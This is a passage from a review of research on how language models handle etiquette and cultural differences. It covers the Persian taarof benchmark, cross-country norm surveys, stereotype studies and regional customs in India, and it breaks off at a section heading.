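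Sadr and colleagues also wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in a character's gender. All five models scored higher when the user was a woman, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-4o scored 43.6% with women and 30.9% with men, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 46.4% and 32.7%. Earlier research suggests Iranians may use more taarof with women, but the expected behaviour in each pair was the same.

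The models' explanations suggest that stereotypes produced some of the extra correct answers. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined and wrote that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up a bus seat because "ladies should be offered a seat". The prompts did not give the models a gender, but the models often answered as men. The judge checked only whether the reply did what taarof required, so a model could get credit for refusing lunch because of a false rule about Iranian men and women. The scores of 34% to 42% may therefore overstate how well the models understood the custom.

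### Teaching a model taarof

The researchers tried three ways of improving Llama 3. In few-shot prompting, they put 12 worked examples in the prompt and left the model unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained it to reproduce appropriate replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained it on pairs of replies, making the appropriate one more probable relative to the inappropriate one. They kept 105 scenarios for testing. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

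| Version of Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected (78 scenarios) | Directness expected (27 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 45 (58%) | no published figure |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59%) | 21 (78%) |
| After DPO | 62 (79%) | 19 (70%) |

Sadr and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting lagged behind both kinds of training. It did lag behind DPO, but supervised fine-tuning produced only one more correct answer than the 12 examples did. A developer could get nearly the same improvement as supervised fine-tuning by adding examples to the prompt.

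DPO brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although the speakers answered a different selection of scenarios. With 78 scenarios, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because most of the scenarios are variations on one another, leaving only about 35 distinct situations in the test set.

Results on the training scenarios are another reason for caution. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was right on 93.5% of the training scenarios that called for taarof but only 59% of the new ones, which suggests it had largely memorised the answers. After DPO, it did better on the new scenarios (79%) than on the training ones (68%). Models usually do worse on unfamiliar material, so luck may have raised the 79% score.

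The researchers never split variations of the same scenario between the training and test sets. But the whole dataset covers only 30 kinds of taarof, so many of the rules in the test set probably appeared in training too. The experiment shows that Llama 3 can learn to apply a rule such as "insist on paying the bill" in new settings. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognise a form of taarof it had not been trained on.

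### Why did Iranians disagree with the answer key?

When the answer key called for taarof, native speakers gave a different answer 18% of the time, or in about 40 of 220 answers. Some of these may be mistakes. Answering in English may also have made participants more direct, as it did the models. Or the key may be wrong about what Iranians do.

The departures from the key were clustered, which supports this last explanation for at least a few scenarios. Individual slips would be scattered across the scenarios. Sadr and colleagues report 88.5% agreement among the native speakers, whose answers matched the key about 85% of the time over all 30 scenarios. If the agreement figure compares whether their answers met the expectation, there must be at least two scenarios on which most of the native speakers departed from the key. This holds whether the figure is the share of answers that sided with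 the majority or the share of pairs of people who matched. On those scenarios, local practice probably differs from the published description, or Iranians understood the situation differently from the researchers.

Some of the expected answers look doubtful. In one scenario, a boss suggests going out for sushi and the employee is allergic to seafood. The expected answer is that the employee should at first keep quiet about dietary needs. Even if some Iranians would do so, an assistant that recommended it could put someone in danger. In another scenario, an Iranian professor invites students to dinner for Thanksgiving, an American holiday, so it is hard to say what local practice would be.

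The key also relies partly on cultural scripts. Several of its rules come from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs around the world, and others from theses and journal articles. The native speakers who reviewed the scenarios could remove obvious mistakes, but five people are too few to show how behaviour varies by age, class or region. Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that taarof changes over time and that their test records it at one moment.

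Researchers disagree on how many refusals the ritual requires. The expected answers in TaarofBench usually involve an initial refusal before acceptance. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), a guest refuses twice and accepts the third offer. A fixed number may not apply when an Iranian host offers tea to a close friend. Sakhaeirad and colleagues based their answers on their own experience of Iranian society, and they warn that these may leave out regional, generational and class differences.

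### Could a model overdo taarof?

The native speakers in the study scored about 82% on the scenarios that call for taarof, so a model that scored 95% would be following the published rules more strictly than they did. Training a model for the highest possible score could therefore make it more ceremonious than Iranians are.

Llama 3's results on the direct scenarios are some evidence that training did not teach it to refuse everything, which would have lowered its score. It went from 17 correct answers out of 27 to 19 after DPO and 21 after supervised fine-tuning. On the larger set of direct scenarios used in training, its score barely changed after DPO, from 87% to 86%.

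These scenarios can detect only some kinds of excess. They take place in Iran, so they can't show whether the trained model would also refuse a cup of tea in Toronto. To use taarof well, a guest also has to know when to stop refusing, but each scenario ends after a single reply, so it can't show whether a model that declines a first offer would accept a later one.

A few of the trained model's successful replies sound overdone. At a cinema, it insisted on paying for a friend's popcorn because the friend was "a guest in our home". In a park, it played a parent with full hands who needed help with a child on the playground equipment. When a friend offered to look after the girl, it declined, saying she would "be fine for a little while". The researchers counted both replies as appropriate because the model insisted on paying in one and declined help in the other.

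Models can also be too formal without any special training. Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and people use *tui* with close friends, siblings and children. In *BanglaSocialBench*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 590 situations and asked which word to use. Most of the models were too polite far more often than too familiar, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. Calling a childhood friend *apni* may sound cold. Sijan and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mostly on formal Bangla. Models that are too direct about taarof can evidently be too deferential elsewhere, so a general instruction to be more polite would not fix both errors.

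### Tests of hospitality elsewhere

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that TaarofBench covers a narrow range of behaviour. Other cultural tests include offers and refusals, but they usually measure whether models can recognise good manners rather than produce them.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested, in Persian, whether seven small open models could recognise Persian customs and superstitions. For each of 81, including taarof, they wrote one scene in which someone follows the custom and one in which someone breaks it. The models had to answer whether the person had acted according to Persian tradition. Gemma 3 12B answered correctly for 92% of the scenes that followed the custom but only 31% of those that broke it. In the taarof scenes, models answered that guests had followed tradition both when they refused twice before accepting and when they accepted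 at once.

A habit of answering yes would produce this pattern, and further training on Persian text seems to have strengthened that habit. Llama 3.1 8B approved 63% of the correct scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of the same model with additional Persian training, approved 91% of the correct scenes but rejected 30% of the violations. Average accuracy across the two kinds of scene was 68% for Llama and about 61% for Dorna2.

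BanglaSocialBench includes 392 multiple-choice questions about social customs in Bangladesh, among them 40 on hospitality, 20 on refusals and 40 on compliments. Across all 392, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with 86.7%, GPT-4o scored 86.2% and Llama 3 8B scored 42.8%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o did far better on these questions than on taarof in English, but this does not show that it knows Bangladeshi manners better than Iranian ones. The Bangladeshi questions were in Bangla and offered four replies, and choosing a modest reply from a list is easier than thinking of one.

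The closest evidence for newer models comes from ArabPref, a test introduced in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026). It covers all 22 members of the Arab League, and its topics include refusing food or tea, accepting second helpings, and ritually declining a gift until the giver offers it again. Each question asks for the appropriate behaviour in one country. The wrong answers include the opposite behaviour and, in most cases, customs from other Arab countries, so a model can't rely on a general idea of Arab hospitality.

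| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The first three models date from 2026, and they still chose the wrong behaviour for a country about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Only about an eighth of the test questions concern hospitality and home life, and the rest cover topics such as dress, alcohol and transport, so the scores don't measure how often the models mishandled an offer of tea. Unlike the models in TaarofBench, the three models did slightly worse in the local language.

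ArabPref also shows that published etiquette advice can be an unreliable basis for judging models' answers. Liang and colleagues used a language model to turn travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions into examples of good and bad behaviour. They then asked native speakers, nearly all of them living in the country concerned, to check the test examples. The reviewers rejected 15% of the English examples overall, but none of the 329 for Egypt and 112 of the 144 for Somalia. The paper lists eight travel and embassy sources for Egypt and none specifically for Somalia.

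Tests in East Asia are less directly about ritual refusal. *The Mask of Civility* (2026) asked models to sort Chinese dialogues into sincere politeness, rudeness and mock politeness, where courteous words carry an insult. DeepSeek and Doubao did best without examples, each scoring 0.86 out of 1. Like taarof, mock politeness requires a model to look past the literal words, but a guest who refuses a gift three times doesn't mean it as an insult. For South Korea, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) includes a story about a dinner guest who fills her own glass before other people's. Two models correctly called this unacceptable, but the prompt included the rule.

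*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a way that was closer to how travellers use an assistant. A simulated user from one of ten East and Southeast Asian regions asked for help over several turns, revealing relevant details gradually, and the assistant had to work out which customs applied. GPT-5 mini gave the best help of the 18 models. The same method could test whether an assistant helps a guest accept at the right moment, since a simulated host could repeat an offer and the user could report each reply. The published examples instead concern practical matters, such as a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a tea ceremony with a hotel.

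## Do models understate or exaggerate differences between countries?

The tests of offers and refusals mark each answer right or wrong for one country. A model understates how much Iranians differ from people elsewhere if it has an Iranian passenger accept a free taxi ride, and exaggerates the difference if it turns down a shared lunch because of a false rule about Iranian men and women. To find out which error is more common, researchers need people in many countries to rate the same behaviour on the same scale.

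*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares survey ratings of everyday norms from 90 societies with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. But other researchers have found models exaggerating national differences in line with familiar stereotypes.

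### Ratings from 90 societies

The survey, called the Global Study of Everyday Norms, ran from July 2023 to May 2024 and had 25,422 participants. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and kissing, with 10 situations, such as being at a party or in a public park. Participants rated scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

The researchers then asked GPT-5 five times to estimate the average rating that people from a given society would give each scenario, and averaged its answers. Based on GPT-5's results, they predicted that the other models would understate the differences between societies and would do better on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. They registered both predictions publicly before testing those models, and both held for all three.

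Compression is the spread between societies in a model's estimates divided by the spread in the survey, with spread measured as a standard deviation. Below 1, the model makes societies look too alike. The cross-cultural correlation shows whether the model knows which societies are more accepting and which less. It is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the survey and 0 when they are unrelated to it. An invented example with three societies shows that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

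| Average rating of eating on a bus | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Model with the right order but small differences | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model with the right order but large differences | −2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model with differences of the right size in the wrong order | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

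The real models did badly on both measures, although they were good at telling which behaviours people within one society accept:

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Random error in the survey explains little of this. After the researchers corrected for it, compression was still between 0.47 and 0.54. The cross-cultural correlations were between 0.26 and 0.40 after correction for both survey error and inconsistency in the models' answers. Compression also stayed far below 1 when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100.

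The last column shows that the models were fairly accurate about manners in general. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than were the ratings of 82% of that society's respondents. This comparison favours the model, since it was estimating the average while the respondents were giving their own opinions. The models also rated scenarios within a society further apart than people did, by a third to a half or more, so a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale can't explain why they put societies too close together.

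Some compression is reasonable for a forecaster with little information. Someone who doesn't know how societies differ minimises squared error by giving them all the same estimate. In general, the best compression equals the correlation, so GPT-5, with a correlation of 0.27, should have had a compression of about 0.27. Its compression was 0.49, which means it understated the differences, but by less than its correlation justified.

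This means a model can understate differences overall and still exaggerate the particular ones it reports. In a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, two societies that the model put one point apart would differ by only about 0.55 points on average in the survey (0.27 divided by 0.49). This is a rough estimate because both figures vary a great deal between scenarios.

### Better on kissing than on talking

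GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting, 0.42 for swearing, 0.33 for eating, 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The order of the behaviours was much the same for the other models.

The survey also asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The models did better where more people answered that it was vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. They found no such advantage for behaviour that people called inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, which would give the models more text to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

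If they are right, the results for kissing may be a poor guide to most etiquette. Accepting tea too quickly isn't vulgar, and the survey had no scenarios about gifts, greetings or hosts.

The models' estimates were also more accurate for richer, more developed societies, even after the researchers removed each society's general tendency to give high or low ratings. But these societies tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and both traits made their ratings easier to estimate. After the researchers accounted for these traits, most or all of the advantage disappeared, depending on the model. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models know more about rich countries.

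The models also had trouble estimating change over time. An earlier survey, conducted between 2000 and 2003, had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies. The researchers asked the models to estimate the ratings for both periods, then compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. Apart from scenarios about headphones, which have become far more common, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were clearly related to the measured changes. Most of these models would therefore probably struggle to tell a traveller which etiquette rules are out of date.

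### Asking in the local language

The taarof study found that models did much better in Persian than in English, so testing in English might have underestimated these models' knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The compression value rose for every model but stayed below 1. It went from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

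When a model reported larger differences between countries, those differences were not always more accurate. When researchers asked Claude about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language rather than in English, its compression score, which is higher when the differences are larger, nearly doubled from 0.41 to 0.80. But its estimates followed the surveyed differences no more closely. On a measure where 1 means full recovery of those differences, it scored 0.40 in English and 0.41 in the local languages. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on this second measure, while GPT-5 did slightly worse.

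One possible reason is that a language can raise or lower all of a model's ratings, whichever country the question is about. Asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German would give the two countries different ratings even if the model knew nothing about either. A developer who looked only at compression would mistake this for an improvement.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The two groups' ratings differed, but none of the four models recovered the difference. On the same measure, where 0 means no recovery, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

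This could happen if the models applied a single idea of Arab manners to both countries, or if they knew too little about either one. The survey had no question about kissing in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison left out the behaviour that GPT-5 judged best. The comparison also covers just one pair of countries and no more than 30 scenarios, so it cannot show how often models confuse countries that share a language.

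### Whose norms are the default?

The researchers also had the models rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave default ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's default ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

The default ratings matched the answers of real Americans much less closely. Depending on the model, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th among the 90 surveyed societies in how closely its answers matched the default ratings. The apparent American default may therefore be closer to the model's own picture of Americans than to the norms Americans reported. A model's default answer is not a good guide to American manners. The weak results for American pictures in NormViz also support this.

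The default ratings were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the nearest society's estimates on a five-point range, and 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of all 90 societies. The models put the societies so close together that none was far from the default.

### Are the survey's students typical?

The survey's participants weren't a representative sample of their societies. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students and the mean age was 28. Most answered online. A typical average rating was based on answers from 54 people, and some were based on far fewer.

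Eriksson and colleagues give three reasons to trust the pattern of differences anyway. The survey's results on belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality correlated with those of nationally representative surveys at 0.85, 0.73 and 0.74. The students' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the full samples' (0.98). Asking GPT-5 about university students in particular barely raised the correlation between its ratings and the students', from 0.28 to 0.30.

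The comparison between students and full samples offers limited reassurance, because students made up most of the full samples. It is weak evidence of what a sixty-year-old host would accept. If students around the world are more alike than their elders, the true differences between societies are larger than those in the survey, and the models understate them even more. But people in some countries may be readier to use the ends of a rating scale. That would make societies look more different than their norms are, and less of the gap between the survey and the models would be due to the models' error.

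None of these problems is likely to explain the whole result, because the models' spread was less than half of the survey's. They affect the exact figures and the rank of any single country more. Developers have also released newer models since the test, which began with GPT-5 in 2025 and added the other three in 2026.

### Norms from film plots

In the survey task, the model gives an average. Stereotypes may be easier to find when it writes in its own words or answers as a person of a given nationality. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in both ways in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*.

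One study used English Wikipedia plot summaries of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People who had lived in the film's country for at least five of the past 15 years wrote down social norms that the plot brought to mind. GPT-4o did the same, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from that country. Other people from the country then rated how accurate each norm was, how specific it was to their culture and whether it reinforced a stereotype.

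The raters found GPT-4o's norms about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the human norms scored slightly higher. They also found the model's norms more generic and less stereotypical. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that the norms were too generic, since a norm that holds almost everywhere is accurate in any country. Telling GPT-4o which country to represent made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already made the country clear.

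The stereotypes appeared when the researchers reversed the task. They collected 338 norms that people had rated as highly stereotypical, along with a few that contradict a stereotype, and had GPT-4o rate them as a person from each country. Chinese raters moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4o mostly disagreed when answering as a Chinese person, although it strongly agreed when given no nationality. Answering as an Iranian, it strongly agreed that society discourages young bachelors from living alone, while Iranian raters were divided.

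Some answers that fitted a stereotype were accurate. GPT-4o predicted that Indians would strongly agree that marrying within one's religion is commendable, and the Indian raters did agree, although they also considered the norm stereotypical. Liu and colleagues rely mainly on four such examples, which can show that stereotypes return but not how often. They tested one model, and many of their raters now live in English-speaking countries, which may have changed their views of what people accept back home.

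Liu and colleagues blame training that discourages models from writing offensive text but leaves the underlying associations in place. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Rating a norm as each nationality in turn requires the model to say how Chinese people differ from Americans, while summarising a plot doesn't.

### Nationality and emotion

In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues asked four models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini) to answer as people from 110 countries. For each of 7,665 events that people had described in an international survey, such as a fight with one's parents, the model had to name the main emotion someone from the assigned country would feel.

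Every nationality was paired with the same events, so any consistent difference in the assigned emotions came from the nationality. The models assigned shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to Africans. They assigned embarrassment and regret more often to people from Western Europe and the countries grouped with it, such as the United States and Australia. For a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame for a Chinese person, citing Confucian family values; frustration for an Indian, on the grounds that such arguments were common in India; and anxiety about the relationship for an American.

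These explanations resemble the research-based stereotypes that Osland and Bird objected to in intercultural training, because they apply a summary of a whole society to one couple's argument about a house.

The human data can't show that the models exaggerated the differences, though. The original survey collected almost equal numbers of events for each of seven emotions, so it doesn't show whether people in Asia feel shame more often than others. Kamruzzaman and colleagues could only check whether the models named the emotion that went with each event. For the 16 countries in the survey, the models were right about joy at least 85% of the time, but their accuracy on shame ranged from 20% for Australians and Americans to 65% for Malawians.

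Assigning a model a nationality doesn't always change its answers about emotion. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that American, Mexican, Nigerian, Danish and Japanese identities made no statistically detectable difference to how models appraised emotional situations. Nationality may affect the word a model picks for a feeling more than its description of the situation behind it, but the studies used different tasks, so their results could differ for other reasons.

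### Guessing where an etiquette rule comes from

Dwivedi, Singh and Modi (2025), in *EtiCor++*, studied etiquette itself, though by world region rather than by country. They collected 47,720 short English texts about dining, travel, visits and business, mostly from travel and government websites. They sorted the texts into five regions and asked five models to identify the region each text came from. When a model guessed wrong, it often chose the region made up of North America, Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Russia:

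| Model | Share of wrong guesses that named the North America and Europe region |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% |

If wrong guesses were spread evenly over the regions, about a fifth would fall in that region. All five models exceeded that share, but the region wasn't always their most common wrong guess. Llama's was East Asia, and Gemma's was the Indian subcontinent.

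Some of these mistakes are weak evidence of bias, because many of the texts would suit several regions. One text advises handing a tip to the waiter instead of leaving it on the table, and the correct answer is Latin America. Another says that seniority matters in business, which the dataset assigns to East Asia. A model that has to match a nearly universal rule to one region may pick the region that appears most in its training data.

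The researchers also had the models write etiquette rules for each region and compared the words they used. In Llama's output, "egalitarian" and "independent" were much more typical of Europe than of India, while "poor", "traditional" and "spicy" were more typical of India. The odds that "egalitarian" would appear were 82 times as high for Europe as for India. Such ratios can be very large for rare words, so they show the direction of a stereotype better than how often it appears. Some of the differences in wording reflect real differences between the regions. Mantras, for example, play a larger part in Indian life than in European life.

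The dataset's other main test deserves less weight. The models had to decide whether a behaviour was acceptable in a region, and they were right only 38% to 46% of the time. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the labels, the prompt or the scoring. The regions are also very broad. East Asia includes both Japan and Indonesia, so a model could confuse the two countries' customs and still be marked correct.

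### Do the findings conflict?

The studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. The compression measure averages over many scenarios, most of which, like reading a newspaper at a party, have no well-known national rule. The film-plot study looked for stereotypes among norms that people had already called stereotypical. A model could exaggerate a few famous differences, miss most of the others, and still understate differences on average.

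In the survey comparison, between 83% and 93% of scenarios, depending on the model, had a compression below 1, meaning that the model showed smaller differences between societies than the survey did. In the rest, the model's differences were at least as large as the survey's. Eriksson and colleagues do not report whether familiar stereotypes caused these exceptions.

A stereotype can also make countries look too similar, as it did when GPT-4o treated the chin flick as offensive everywhere.

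Whether models exaggerate or understate differences between countries also depends on how the prompt describes the respondent. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer questions about values and personality as 300 simulated people from each country. They measured how much the distributions of answers differed between countries, as a percentage of the real differences. When the prompt gave only the country, the figures ranged from 184% to 501%. When it gave a detailed profile, with the person's job, religion, personality and hobbies, the same four models produced figures from 14% to 59%.

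These percentages aren't comparable with compression, because they grow faster than the differences themselves. When Chae and colleagues made every real difference 50% larger, their measure rose to 231% or 254%, depending on the survey. The effect of detailed profiles is also partly artificial. The researchers drew personal traits from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar personalities and beliefs from the start.

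In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), Wang had two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a respondent's age and gender, Qwen's country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but the averages had only 22% of the real spread. Qwen therefore got the order of the countries partly right but greatly understated the differences between them. This seems at first to contradict the result for country-only prompts.

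The two results are compatible if the models gave nearly the same answer for everyone in a country. Suppose every simulated Argentine answers 7 out of 10 and every simulated German answers 8. The averages are close, so Wang's measure would show small differences. But no Argentine and German give the same answer, so Chae and colleagues' measure would show the largest possible difference. Neither paper tests this explanation, though Wang found that Qwen's answers varied only about 60% as much as real people's. A model that gives everyone in a country the same answer also fails to show whom a norm applies to, whether it understates or exaggerates differences between countries.

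Wang also estimated a country's answers without a model, by averaging those of its neighbours. This ranked countries about as well as Qwen did and came much closer to their actual averages. Neighbours' answers can therefore be a decent guide to attitudes in Europe. Neighbours' customs are a riskier guide to etiquette, because customs can change sharply at a border, as head movements do between Bulgaria and Greece.

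Models can also understate differences outside manners and values. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models greatly understated how much life satisfaction differs between countries after allowing for factors such as income and health. The evidence so far suggests that models usually understate differences when they estimate averages over a broad set of questions. They are more likely to exaggerate differences when the question concerns a familiar stereotype or when they play a typical citizen.

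### One story with different names

A study of AI-generated children's stories suggests how a model could make countries seem too similar and also stereotype them in the same answer. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3.

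The researchers trained a program to identify the intended nationality of a story, which it did almost perfectly for stories by GPT-4o mini. They then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, a few at a time, until the program did no better than chance. They had to remove 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models. The remaining text of stories for different nationalities had more wording in common than the full stories did, and more than when the researchers removed the same number of words at random.

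Stories for all 193 nationalities included the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a different name. In another recurring line, a child loved to play a sport that changed with the country, such as baseball for America, cricket for India and hockey for Canada. Stories often featured a school called "[word] Academy" or "[word] Elementary", and for South Korea the word could be "hanbok", the country's traditional dress.

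Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert national details into a shared template. The details distinguish countries, but the plot and the values may hardly change. Advice about etiquette could follow the same pattern. For visitors to Bulgaria, it might consist of general remarks about punctuality and respect for elders, plus the rule about reversed nodding. That would understate most differences between Bulgarian manners and those of other countries, and exaggerate the best-known one.

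The stories support this only indirectly. The program had learned from complete stories, so it may have relied on names and places and missed subtler differences that remained after these were removed. Stories for the same nationality were still slightly more alike than stories for different ones. Even after the removals, GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences on average.

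There is even less evidence that the national details were stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with a published list of stereotypes, and for GPT-4o mini, Australia had the highest match, at about 2% of the words. Naming a boy Arjun, for example, marks him as Indian without implying anything false about Indians. However, the list covers only some stereotypes, and comparing words with it would miss a stereotype expressed through the plot.

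Children's stories also tend to follow stock patterns, whoever writes them, and the study had no human stories for comparison. More importantly, advice about manners can be correct or incorrect, unlike a story. Some of the advice that models repeat for every country may be right, since people in many places expect guests to thank their hosts. To show that a shared template causes errors in etiquette, researchers would have to compare both the repeated advice and the national details with what people in each country accept. The survey of 90 societies could provide some of this evidence for eating or using a phone in public, but it doesn't cover whether a guest should accept a second cup of tea.

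## Do models know whom a custom applies to?

A model could estimate every country's average correctly and still give a guest bad advice. People in one part of a country may not follow a custom common elsewhere in it, neighbouring countries may share the custom, and a particular host may not care about it. Comparisons between countries can't show whether a model gets this right, because they treat each country as a single unit. In 2026, researchers tested this more directly. INDICA covers the regions of India, ScopeBench covers 49 countries, and PACT covers people who would rather not follow the local custom.

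### Regions of India

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, January 2026) introduced INDICA to find out how far everyday customs vary within India and whether models know the differences. The researchers recruited 25 people online, five each from North, South, East, West and Central India, who had spent most of their lives in their region. All 25 answered the same 611 questions about subjects such as gifts, greetings, festivals, saving and traffic. If at least four of a region's five respondents agreed, their answer counted as the region's. The researchers kept the 515 questions for which at least one region had an answer.

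One question was "What is the most common gift given to new parents?"

| Region | Answer |
|---|---|
| North | Jewellery |
| South | Bangles |
| East | Clothes |
| West | Clothes |
| Central | Jewellery and sweets |

The researchers added a region to each question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and asked the models for a one-sentence reply. They asked each model every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the replies with the region's answer.

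| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

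If partly correct replies earn half a point, all eight models score between 49.5% and 52.6%.

The low share of fully correct replies is weak evidence that the models lack knowledge, because the judge had to mark a reply as only partly correct if it added anything the respondents had not mentioned, even if the addition was accurate. For example, one model answered correctly that pupils stay in their classroom while teachers rotate, but lost half a point for adding that some secondary schools do it differently. The researchers checked 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct replies and found that 89 got the core answer right and only added to it. If that sample is typical, about 81% of Claude's replies contained everything in the expected answer.

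The additions can still mislead a traveller. Respondents in West India said that people avoid wearing black on auspicious religious holidays. Claude's reply also mentioned the new moon, periods of mourning, avoiding white at festivals, and avoiding black on Tuesdays and Saturdays. Madhusudan and colleagues suspect that models give a generic account of Indian customs instead of drawing on knowledge of the region. A model that did this could still score about half. For example, answering "clothes, jewellery or sweets" to the question about new parents would probably earn half a point in almost every region, even if the model didn't know how the regions differ. The researchers do not report how much the replies changed with the region, which would test this more directly.

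### How much do the regions differ?

The researchers conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional, because the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 (39.4%) of the 132 questions that had an answer in every region. On the other 383 questions, people in at least one region disagreed too much among themselves for that region to have an answer.

Pairs of regions look more alike. When both regions had an answer, they agreed 60% (South and East) to 68% (North and Central) of the time. The matching was also strict. For example, "silk" did not match "silk and cotton" as the fabric for celebrations.

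With five respondents per region, chance alone can create a regional difference. If Indians everywhere were evenly split between two customs, at least four of a region's five respondents would still agree 37.5% of the time, and two regions with that much agreement would favour different customs half the time. The same five people also answered every question for their region, so one respondent from an unusual household could affect hundreds of answers. All the respondents were English-speaking internet users, and village customs may differ from theirs.

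Some of the differences are real. For games at the harvest festival, South Indians named *jallikattu*, a bull-taming contest, while Central Indians named kite flying. Agreement also varied by subject in a plausible way. All five regions agreed on 12 of the 53 questions about traffic, 9 of the 86 about personal relations (including visits, gifts and greetings), and only 2 of the 109 about festivals and rituals.

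Disagreement within a region matters just as much for advice. Respondents in East India agreed on an answer to only 54% of the 515 questions, and even in West India, which had the most agreement, the figure was 69%. Asked how people signal without speaking that they are full, respondents in the North, East and West agreed on touching or patting the stomach. In the South and Central regions, no answer had four supporters. A model that names one gesture for South India would overstate the agreement among the five respondents there.

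### Which region stands for India?

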